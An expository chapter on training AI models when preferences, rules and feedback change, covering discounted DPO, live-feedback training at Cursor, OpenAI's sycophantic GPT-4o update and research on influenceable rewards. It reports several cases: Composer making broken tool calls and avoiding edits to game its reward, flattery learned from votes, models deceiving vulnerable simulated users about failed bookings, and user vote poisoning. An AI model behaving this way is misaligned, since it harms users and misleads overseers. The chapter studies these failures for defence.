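A rule change rarely requires re-labelling the whole test set. Suppose the ban on fund recommendations changes the correct verdict on 150 of 2,000 exchanges. A rule-reading filter can help find these by judging every exchange under both the old and new rules. Reviewers then check the exchanges where the two verdicts differ. They should also check a random sample of the others, because the filter may have failed to apply the change. If they check 100 and find no outdated labels, up to about 3% of the rest could still have them, at 95% confidence.

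Overall accuracy is a poor test of the updated system. A filter that did not apply the new ban could get all 150 changed exchanges wrong and still score 92.5% by being right on the other 1,850. The operator should report accuracy on the 150 changed exchanges separately and use the rest to check for new mistakes.

If a filter takes the rules as input, the operator can also test it under both the old and new rules on each exchange whose correct verdict has changed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this with images, pairing the same image with two policies that require opposite decisions. If a pair counts as correct only when both verdicts are right, a filter that blocks everything scores zero, and so does one that always follows the old rules.

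## Learning from preferences that change over time

People's preferences for one answer over another usually change without announcement, so a developer who has collected judgements for a year may find that the old and new ones disagree. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard training method to this problem by giving older judgements less weight.

### Judgements without dates

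Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers a to a′ is σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both does not change it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF, including the penalty β for moving away from a reference model π_ref, but it trains the policy directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model. For the policy π that best meets this goal,

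r(x, a) = β ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + β ln Z(x),

where Z(x) depends only on the prompt. A response's reward is therefore visible in how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model did. In the Bradley–Terry formula the two Z(x) terms cancel. If a is the response the annotator preferred, the remaining difference is

h = β ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β ln(π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x)),

and DPO minimises the sum of −ln σ(h) over all judgements.

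Neither formula includes the date of a judgement, so a response has the same reward in January and December, and every judgement has the same weight in the sum. If most annotators preferred a in January and a′ in December, DPO treats the conflict as noise and fits the majority preference over the whole period.

### Weighting judgements by age

Son and colleagues add a date to the reward, r(x, a, t), and assume that annotators at time t choose according to the rewards of that time. The developer wants a policy for the present, T, but has only earlier judgements. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) uses them as if they concerned today's rewards, and multiplies each by a weight that shrinks with age:

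loss = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) ln σ(h_i)

Here t_i is the date of judgement i, and γ is now a discount between 0 and 1. Judgements from the latest period have weight 1, those from the period before have weight γ, and so on. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The gradient shows what each judgement does to the model:

−Σ β γ^(T − t_i − 1) σ(−h_i) [∇ ln π(a_i|x_i) − ∇ ln π(a′_i|x_i)]

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−h_i) is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it ranks it correctly. An outdated judgement therefore has the largest effect on a model that has correctly learned the new preference, and only the discount limits that effect.

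Suppose a developer collects ten equal-sized monthly batches of comparisons between responses A and B. Annotators prefer A 80% of the time in the first seven months and 30% in the last three. The table shows several ways to estimate the current preference. The effective number of batches, (Σw)² / Σw² for batch weights w, is roughly the number of equally weighted batches that would give the same precision.

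| Weighting | Estimated preference for A | Effective number of batches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 65% | 10 |
| Monthly discount of 0.7 | 46% | 5.4 |
| Monthly discount of 0.5 | 36% | 3.0 |
| Last seven batches only | 59% | 7 |
| Last three batches only | 30% | 3 |

A discount of 0.7 moves the estimate to the correct side of 50% but leaves it 16 percentage points too high. If preferences had not changed, the same discount would have increased the sampling error by more than a third with no benefit.

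Whether the estimate is above or below 50% matters a great deal, because DPO can turn a mild preference in the data into a strong one in the policy. This example uses β = 0.1, the value Son and colleagues used for language models, and a reference model that gives A and B equally often. If training reaches the minimum of the loss for this one pair, the policy gives A 99.8% of the time with equal weights, 18% with the 0.7 discount, and 0.02% with only the last three batches.

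### The regret bound

Regret here is the expected reward, by today's preferences, that the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for the same goal. Son and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

d × B_T^(1/2) × n^(−1/4),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of judgements. B_T is the drift budget, a limit on the total distance the best parameters move over the whole period. The proof separates learning error, which comes from having a finite number of noisy judgements, from tracking error, which comes from using judgements made under old preferences. It sets γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT)), so more drift calls for a stronger discount.

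If total drift stays the same, a developer needs 16 times as many judgements to halve the bound. Without drift, the usual rate is n^(−1/2), which requires only four times as many. The theorem also assumes that the number of judgements grows in step with the number of periods, so collecting more data takes longer and preferences may drift further in that time. If they drift at a steady rate, B_T grows in proportion to n and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The bound improves only if total drift grows more slowly than √n.

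The developer has to know B_T in advance, which is unrealistic for people's opinions. The theorem also covers only policies that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the features too. It assumes that parameters and features are bounded, that each period's best policy corresponds to one set of parameters, and that the reference model produces varied enough responses. Every period must also supply some judgements, but not too many.

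### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on a small artificial problem with 16 possible responses and 20 judgements in each of 100 periods. Preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the periods, changed gradually during the second, and stayed fixed again during the last. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97, and ordinary DPO did clearly worse. The theorem's formula would give a discount of about 0.94 here, which is within that range.

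They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023, on three datasets with simulated drift:

- Survey questions on global issues, with preferences moving gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points.
- 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. The labels switched suddenly from one reward model's verdicts to another's at period 51, 66 or 81.
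- 15,000 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The labels switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score, either suddenly or gradually.

The baselines were DPO, a related method called IPO, and DPO with the date written into the prompt. On the survey questions, NS-DPO ranked over 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignored dates. Writing the date into the prompt made little difference. After sudden changes, NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 points when the change was recent and affected most pairs. It was over 10 points for the gradual move from helpfulness to safety.

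The weights explain much of this. When the change came at period 81, only 20% of the judgements reflected the new preference. The discount of 0.95 that the researchers used on UltraFeedback gave those judgements about 64% of the total weight.

NS-DPO also matched DPO on UltraFeedback when preferences did not change, and Son and colleagues take this as a reason to use it even when drift is uncertain. But that test had 10,000 comparisons, and a discount of 0.95 over 100 periods leaves the equivalent of about 39 periods of data. A developer with a few hundred comparisons could lose more from discounting.

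All of this drift is simulated. In two of the three datasets, the changing preferences come from reward models rather than people. For the sudden switches between helpfulness and safety, the researchers set the discount using the date of the change, which an operator would have to estimate. The accuracy figures measure how well the model ranks prepared pairs, not how often its own responses cause harm.

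The prompt distribution is also fixed in both the theory and the tests. In real traffic, topics and preferences change together. A monthly discount of 0.7 leaves year-old judgements with 1.4% of their original weight, so as tax season approached, last year's judgements of a chatbot's tax answers would have almost no effect on its training, even if people's preferences were the same.

### Windows and restarts

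A sliding window gives full weight to recent judgements and none to older ones. In the artificial problem, Son and colleagues' windowed version of DPO worked best with a window of 33 periods, which covered exactly the time since preferences had settled. Longer windows lowered accuracy because they included conflicting judgements, while a window of ten reached a similar result more slowly. NS-DPO needed fewer training steps and was less sensitive to its setting. But in the A and B example, a window of three months works better than a discount of 0.5 at the same effective sample size, because it leaves out all the old judgements. The discount is safer when the developer doesn't know when the change happened.

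Another approach is to detect when preferences change and start learning again. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) studies this for an algorithm that repeatedly chooses two options and learns only which one wins. One of its methods, DETECT, runs a standard learner to find the favourite, then compares it with every other option, keeping a separate window of recent results for each comparison. When these results show a change, DETECT resets the learner.

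A drop from 80% to 30% is obvious after one month of 100 judgements. Detecting a drop from 52% to 48% with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 2,500 judgements before the change and another 2,500 after it. Yet with a small β, this smaller drop is enough to reverse which response the policy favours.

Theory suggests how much change such learners can handle. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) measures total regret over T rounds against the best option at each moment. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its bound for K options and S switches in preferences is √(SKT), so quadrupling the number of switches doubles the bound. For continuous change, the bound is V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total variation. *ANACONDA* (2022) aims for nearly optimal regret without knowing the amount of change in advance,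 and does not count changes among options that were never going to win. NS-DPO has neither advantage. However, the dueling-bandit learners choose which pair to compare next, which a developer with a finished dataset cannot do.

Sometimes people's ratings change even though their preferences don't. An annotator who grows stricter during a session may give a mediocre response seven points at the start and a good one six at the end. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which trains agents from people's real-time ratings, compares only ratings from the same five seconds and ignores differences below 5% of the range. This removes the effect of changes in strictness, but not the effect of a real change in which response people prefer.

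### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting old judgements lowers the weight of all of them, including those from people whose preferences stayed the same. *PEARL* (2026) is designed for drift that affects only some users. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users changed quickly over three rounds and then settled. By round ten, *PEARL* was 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method that did not explore. The paper leaves out drift that never stops, on the grounds that real preferences settle.

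Developers can also keep preferences outside the weights. The agents in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) have an explicit memory for each user, so they can update a favourite drink without changing the other entries. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) infers the current reward from examples in the model's input. It also uses how long people took to choose, because response time helps show how strong a preference is, beyond what the choice alone shows.

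Other methods are designed to keep all the old preferences. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on six preference datasets in sequence, mixing in stored examples from earlier ones. It multiplies the DPO loss by (1 − σ(h))², so pairs the model has already learned have less effect on training. The factor is 0.01 when σ(h) = 0.9 and 0.81 when σ(h) = 0.1. The final average score was 37.7, compared with 32.2 for ordinary replay of old examples and 38.0 for training on everything at once.

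That works when old and new preferences are compatible. If people have changed their minds, the updated model disagrees with the stored judgement, so the loss gives that example nearly full weight. An operator would need to remove outdated examples first.

### Real change or noise

Real preference data can appear to have drifted even when the old judgements are still useful. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a development process for social chatbots with real users and reports its reward models' accuracy on successive batches from September to December 2024. On each new batch of static chats, the existing reward model was right only 56% to 62% of the time, which rose to 72% to 74% after it was also trained on that batch. But the last reward model, trained on all the batches, scored 74% on the September batch, compared with 73% for the first.

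If people had reversed their preferences on similar material, training on the new batches should have lowered the reward model's accuracy on the old one. The new batches seem instead to have contained material the model had not seen. The developers credit their consistent annotation guidelines. They did not test discounting older judgements, but doing so here would have given less weight to judgements that were still valid. Any developer can run the same accuracy check before choosing a discount.

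People also give inconsistent answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Among the 404 who completed at least three sessions, average instability on repeated questions ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher when the choice was hard. Models trained on a participant's own answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable than for stable participants, and in most tests the errors grew with time.

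Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Discounting older answers makes sense under the first explanation but is harmful under the second, because it gives the most weight to the most careless answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Their study covered at most two weeks, so it provides little evidence about slower changes in values, or about preferences that the AI system itself has altered.

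### Old safety judgements that still hold

In Son and colleagues' safety test, preferences shifted from helpfulness to safety, so giving recent judgements more weight also favoured safer responses. The method would follow the opposite shift just as well. If recent annotators rewarded fuller answers and rarely saw dangerous requests, discounting older judgements would reduce the influence of earlier judgements about safety.

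Suppose that nine months ago, reviewers made 50 judgements that a chatbot should not help someone find a former partner's new address. The rule is unchanged, but nobody has made such a request since. If a judgement's weight is multiplied by 0.7 each month, each of the 50 now has about 4% of the weight of a new one, so together they count for about two new judgements. If annotators this month preferred the more detailed answer to three harmless requests for a business address, those three preferences could outweigh the 50 older judgements wherever the model treats the requests as similar. After another nine months, the 50 together would count for less than a tenth of one new judgement. A fixed-size store that deletes its oldest examples first, like the one in *LifeAlign*, could delete all 50.

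The regret bound offers little protection against errors on rare requests because it averages over prompts. If one type of request makes up one in 10,000 prompts, a model can get every such request wrong and barely change the average.

An operator can respond by letting safety judgements expire when the rule behind them changes, whatever their age:

loss = −Σ_preferences γ^(T − t_i − 1) ln σ(h_i) − λ Σ_safety v_i ln σ(h_i)

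Here v_i is 1 if the judgement is valid under the current rules and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the importance of safety. The idea resembles the separate reward and harm models in *Safe RLHF*. *CharacterFlywheel* also adds internal safety data to two of its training stages, while its reinforcement learning concentrates on engagement.

None of these studies compares discounted safety data with separately weighted safety data. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026), which used DPO to train a model on harmlessness and then on helpfulness alone. This amounts to giving the old safety judgements no weight. Accuracy on harmlessness fell from 67% to 61% on one dataset but stayed at about 96% on another, which had a much stronger safety signal. The benefit of weighting safety data separately may therefore depend on how clearly the data distinguish good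 responses from bad ones.

Treating safety judgements separately could make the model refuse too much. With a discount of 0.7, the total weight of the ordinary judgements never exceeds 3.3 monthly batches, however long the operator collects them. Undiscounted safety judgements keep accumulating, so with a fixed λ they would gradually dominate training. The operator can prevent excessive refusals by fixing the safety data's share of the total weight and by including judgements in which a helpful answer was preferred to a needless refusal.

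## Updating a deployed model from live user feedback

Developers can also use the product itself to learn what people want. Votes, accepted suggestions and annoyed replies may arrive within minutes and cost almost nothing to collect. But they show only how users reacted, and a model trained on them can learn to get good reactions without giving good help.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains Composer on real sessions in a cycle of about five hours:

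1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Its software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.
4. A set of tests, including one called CursorBench, checks the new version for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

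Cursor had already used this approach on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

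0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should show it only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before on the same traffic. Nearly all the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

The algorithm itself requires frequent releases. It moves the weights in the direction

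average of R(x, a) ∇ ln π(a|x),

where R is the reward for response a to input x. The formula holds only if the responses came from the current policy π. After an update, the old data describe a policy that has changed, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more. For Tab, releasing a version and gathering the next batch took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and these are a company's results for a coding product. None of the three metrics measures harm, so an edit that runs well but has a security hole can stay in the code for years and count as a success.

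Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards in ways that did not help users. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer could avoid the negative reward for a failed attempt by making a broken call. It began to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

A subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many, and without a correction the rate of editing falls steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

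Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide, because real users have work to finish and will notice when the model cheats. This is plausible if the model stops editing code, but much less plausible if the flaw is one users can't see.

Live training also has practical limits. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano said that Cursor can't build a model this way from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and it would get no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, added that a model in simulation can try one task 16 or 128 times, which shows more precisely what works. With a real user, the model gets one attempt, and the user sees any failure. However, Cassano said that models sometimes recognise a simulated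 environment and learn tricks that work only there.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

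The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably amplified the rise in sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the votes.

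A hypothetical example shows how a modest weight on votes could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while users' votes put the flattering answer 0.6 points ahead. If votes have weight w in the total, the flattering answer wins when

0.6w > 0.2(1 − w),

which is true for any w above 25%. The main signal still has three times the weight of the votes at that point.

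OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related issues. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the offline evaluations looked good and users in a small A/B test liked it. The A/B test was weak evidence about sycophancy. Users who rewarded flattery during training would probably do so again in the test, which relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had trained the model to improve.

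The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which partly reduced the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version's weights, which took about 24 hours and fully fixed the problem.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

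The model's flattery had become a more serious flaw because people were using ChatGPT differently. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which was less common a year earlier. Flattering someone about a poem does little damage, but flattery can be dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking medication.

### Continual learning or reviewed updates

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed reinforcement learning systems should never stop learning. Their argument applies when the environment is too complex for the system to find an optimal policy with its capacity, data and computing power, and when a trustworthy reward signal remains available after release, which they call "measurable deployment". A checkers program that has solved the game doesn't need to keep learning, because further training couldn't improve it.

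They point out that conditions, goals and requests can drift, and that a system's own actions can also change its environment, as when recommendations alter what people like. They suggest that operators deciding whether to invest in continual learning ask whether the system will keep receiving rewards, whether its performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is too costly, slow or limited.

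In 2021, for example, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using live results to update how it matches drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver, which changes which matches are possible next. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Before the worldwide launch, Lyft alternated between the old and new methods to measure the difference.

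Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is not a safe alternative, because it degrades or needs people to intervene. They recommend continuous monitoring of safety constraints and a fallback policy that the operator can switch on if the learner misbehaves. They also suggest simulating drift during development to see how the system performs.

The reply shows that never updating is dangerous, but not that updating towards a live reward is safer than updating after review. A completed ride is close to what Lyft wants, whereas a satisfied user is weak evidence that a chatbot's answer was harmless, since someone who gets help with fraud may also be satisfied. The paper's argument applies only when the signal is trustworthy, so it supports continual learning about usefulness in some products much better than continual learning about harm.

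GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, is an example of slower updates. GitHub originally tried to maximise the share of suggestions that users accepted. *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to optimise for how much accepted code users kept. For a related feature that suggests the next edit, GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and puts each through offline tests, use by its own staff and an A/B test. This review gives people time to discover that a reward is wrong before the next version is trained further on it.

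The difference in speed matters most for rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that a version breaks the rules less than 0.1% of the time, reviewers need about 3,000 randomly chosen responses with no violations. With a new version every five hours, they would have to judge more than 14,000 responses a day. An operator could test small updates less thoroughly, but small changes can accumulate.

Frequent updates also make it hard for customers to know which model they are using. In *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), a thread on Cursor's forum, a user blamed a sudden drop in quality on retraining every five hours. Cursor support replied that Composer 2 was static and attributed the trouble to a bug, empty responses, a usage limit and an overlong conversation. The reply shows that Cursor did not retrain every version of Composer on the five-hour cycle.

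### When a system changes the preferences it serves

All these methods measure the model by its users' reactions, but a chatbot can also change what its users want and therefore how they judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover such changes.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It consists of

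(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ),

where S is the set of states, Θ the set of cognitive states and A the set of actions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each next state and next θ, so an action can change the person as well as the world. R_θ is the reward as judged by a person in cognitive state θ. If no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach, the mathematics alone can't say what the system should do.

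Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Exposure makes him a believer, and believers rate it at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Let doing nothing score zero. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every one of H steps and counts his rating at the time, the total is

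−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Measured by Bob's satisfaction at each moment, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is worse than doing nothing over one step, equal over two, and better over three or more. A system that maximises this measure over three steps would therefore do so against his original wishes.

The result depends on which Bob counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment:

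| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Influence it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changing people if their later approval outweighs early objections | Influence that doesn't pay off within the period considered |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any change that the changed person approves of | Influence that the person comes to regret |
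| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeping people as they were, or pushing them towards a goal they will later reject | Changing people just to make them easier to please |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Influence that those preferences favour | Counting approval that the system itself created |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment | None | Any change from how preferences would have developed anyway, even an improvement |
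| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Influence that pays off immediately | Accepting a cost now for a later benefit |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Whatever those preferences favour | Anything they rate as worse, whatever the person now wants |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could reach | Influence that no version of the person rates below inaction | Anything that even one version rates below inaction |

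Under final reward, the system would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because the new believer would rate that step at +100. Under initial reward, it would leave him alone if he started in his natural state. But if he started as a believer, it would keep him a believer and pull him back if he changed his mind. Under ParetoUD, it would have to do nothing, because Bob in his natural state objects to any exposure.

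Optimizing for initial reward can also make a person miserable. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid such outcomes by being so cautious that they often allow only inaction. ParetoUD would at least allow a tutor to change a student's interests if every version of the student preferred that to having no tutor.

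Optimising over a longer period does not reliably solve the problem. It may stop a system from using clickbait, which a system that considers only the next click will use because it raises satisfaction now, even though it lowers trust later. But a longer period also gives the system time to gain reward by changing people, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove this in general for permanent changes between two sets of preferences. If the changed person's average rating can exceed the best average available without the change, then maximising real-time reward over a long enough period always favours the change. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction could therefore expose flattery that users regret, but it could also reward flattery that changes what satisfies them.

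Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that everyone's preferences are known. These simplifications strengthen the main conclusion, because none of the eight notions works well in every case even with perfect information. An operator therefore still has to decide which influence is acceptable.

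### Manipulation learned from votes

In Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, this incentive produced harmful behaviour in real language models, although with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and rated its responses, and the researchers trained it on those it had received especially good or bad ratings for. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

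- In therapy-style chats, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or act violently.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the bad consequences.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with even extreme views.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users vulnerable, for example by describing them as easily convinced or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

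Averages can hide this almost completely. Suppose that personal conversations make up 1.9% of a chatbot's messages, that 2% of the people having them are vulnerable, and that the chatbot gives those people harmful answers 90% of the time. The overall violation rate is

0.019 × 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.034%,

well below a limit of 0.1%. Standard tests also missed the change. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training.

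The remedies Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the behaviour. In the booking test, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In therapy chats and political conversations, the model could learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter had classified as harmless.

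When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it can't show whether the model "intended" to manipulate anyone. But the result suggests that an operator who reads only the reasoning could be misled.

The simulated users make these results uncertain. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in one setting was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it and could then rate the chatbot more highly. They also used small models from 2024, although the effect also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. Their strongest point doesn't require most users to behave like the simulated ones, since a small vulnerable group was enough to produce the effect.

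There is also evidence that sycophantic models influence real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Brief conversations with sycophantic models made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Yet users tended to prefer those models, so their votes would reward sycophancy.

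### Unrepresentative and malicious votes

Users who vote may have different preferences from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 users see both a frank answer and a flattering one, and 900 prefer the frank one while 100 prefer the flattering one. If 5% of the first group and 60% of the second group vote, the frank answer gets 45 votes and the flattering one gets 60. A model trained on those votes would learn to favor the flattering answer, even though 90% of users prefer the frank one.

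The operator can't correct this by weighting, as it can with randomly audited content, because it rarely knows how likely each user is to vote. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would help, although some would still decline. If the operator removes information about users, the model can't target a vulnerable group, but the group's votes can still affect the answers everyone gets. This is because a model that can't tell types of user apart learns an average of their preferences, according to theoretical work cited in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026).

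Some users vote on responses in order to corrupt the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could make lasting changes to a model trained on user feedback. These changes affected all users and included false facts, invented financial news and a tendency to write insecure code. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises PoisonBench, a benchmark in which small amounts of poisoned preference data had disproportionate effects.

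An operator can cap how much any one account contributes to an update and hold back votes until it has checked them for coordination. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Mathematical guarantees exist only for much simpler systems. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies how to certify that a learning system will withstand an attacker who adapts as the system learns, and applies this to a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings. That reward model is a weighted sum of fixed text features, which is far easier to analyse than a chatbot.

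### Which signals should drive updates

A signal is safer to train on when the user can see whether the model succeeded, when the model can't easily raise the signal by other means, and when a mistake does limited damage. By those tests, a reasonable division for an operator might be:

| Signal | Use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of generated code | Train directly, counting broken attempts as failures | Code can pass the tests and still be insecure |
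| Edits that users keep | Train on usefulness, with separate security tests | Users keep flaws they haven't noticed |
| Thumbs-up votes | Train on style in low-stakes conversations, with a capped weight | Votes reward flattery and false claims of success |
| Thumbs-down votes and complaints | Send to reviewers | Users also object to correct refusals |
| Longer or more frequent use | Monitor only | Use can rise because people become dependent |
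| Reviewers' verdicts under the current rules | Train on harm | Verdicts are slow and few, and reviewers can be persuaded too |

Paid reviewers have one advantage over users as a source of feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the person who will grade it, so it can't adapt its manipulation to that person. It can still learn tricks that work on reviewers in general. An operator should therefore also test the model on conversations like those it trained on, especially with users who seem vulnerable, because general benchmarks may not trigger the manipulation it learned.

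User reports could justify a stricter setting before anyone has reviewed them, since waiting might let serious harm continue. But a coordinated group could use false reports to make a chatbot refuse legitimate questions, such as those about contraception. An operator can limit that damage by making the stricter setting expire within a day or two unless reviewers confirm the problem.

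## What can be guaranteed when goals and constraints both change

An operator that updates a model from live feedback wants more useful answers while keeping harm under a limit. Online learning theory covers how well an algorithm that learns while it acts can do both when rewards (here, usefulness) and costs (here, harm) keep changing. If they can change without limit, no algorithm can fully achieve both goals.

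### Regret, violation and the comparator

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. For a chatbot, the state could be the conversation so far, the action could be its next message, and the cost could be the harm that message does.

The learner acts for T rounds, each of which may be a whole conversation. In round t it chooses a policy π_t before it knows that round's rewards and costs. The policy's expected reward is V_t(π_t), and its expected cost, G_t(π_t), should be at most α. Two totals measure the learner's performance:

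regret = Σ [V_t(π*) − V_t(π_t)]

violation = Σ [G_t(π_t) − α]

Here π* is the comparator, the best policy of some kind in hindsight. If total regret and total violation both grow more slowly than T, their averages per round shrink towards zero. A total of √T, for example, averages 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

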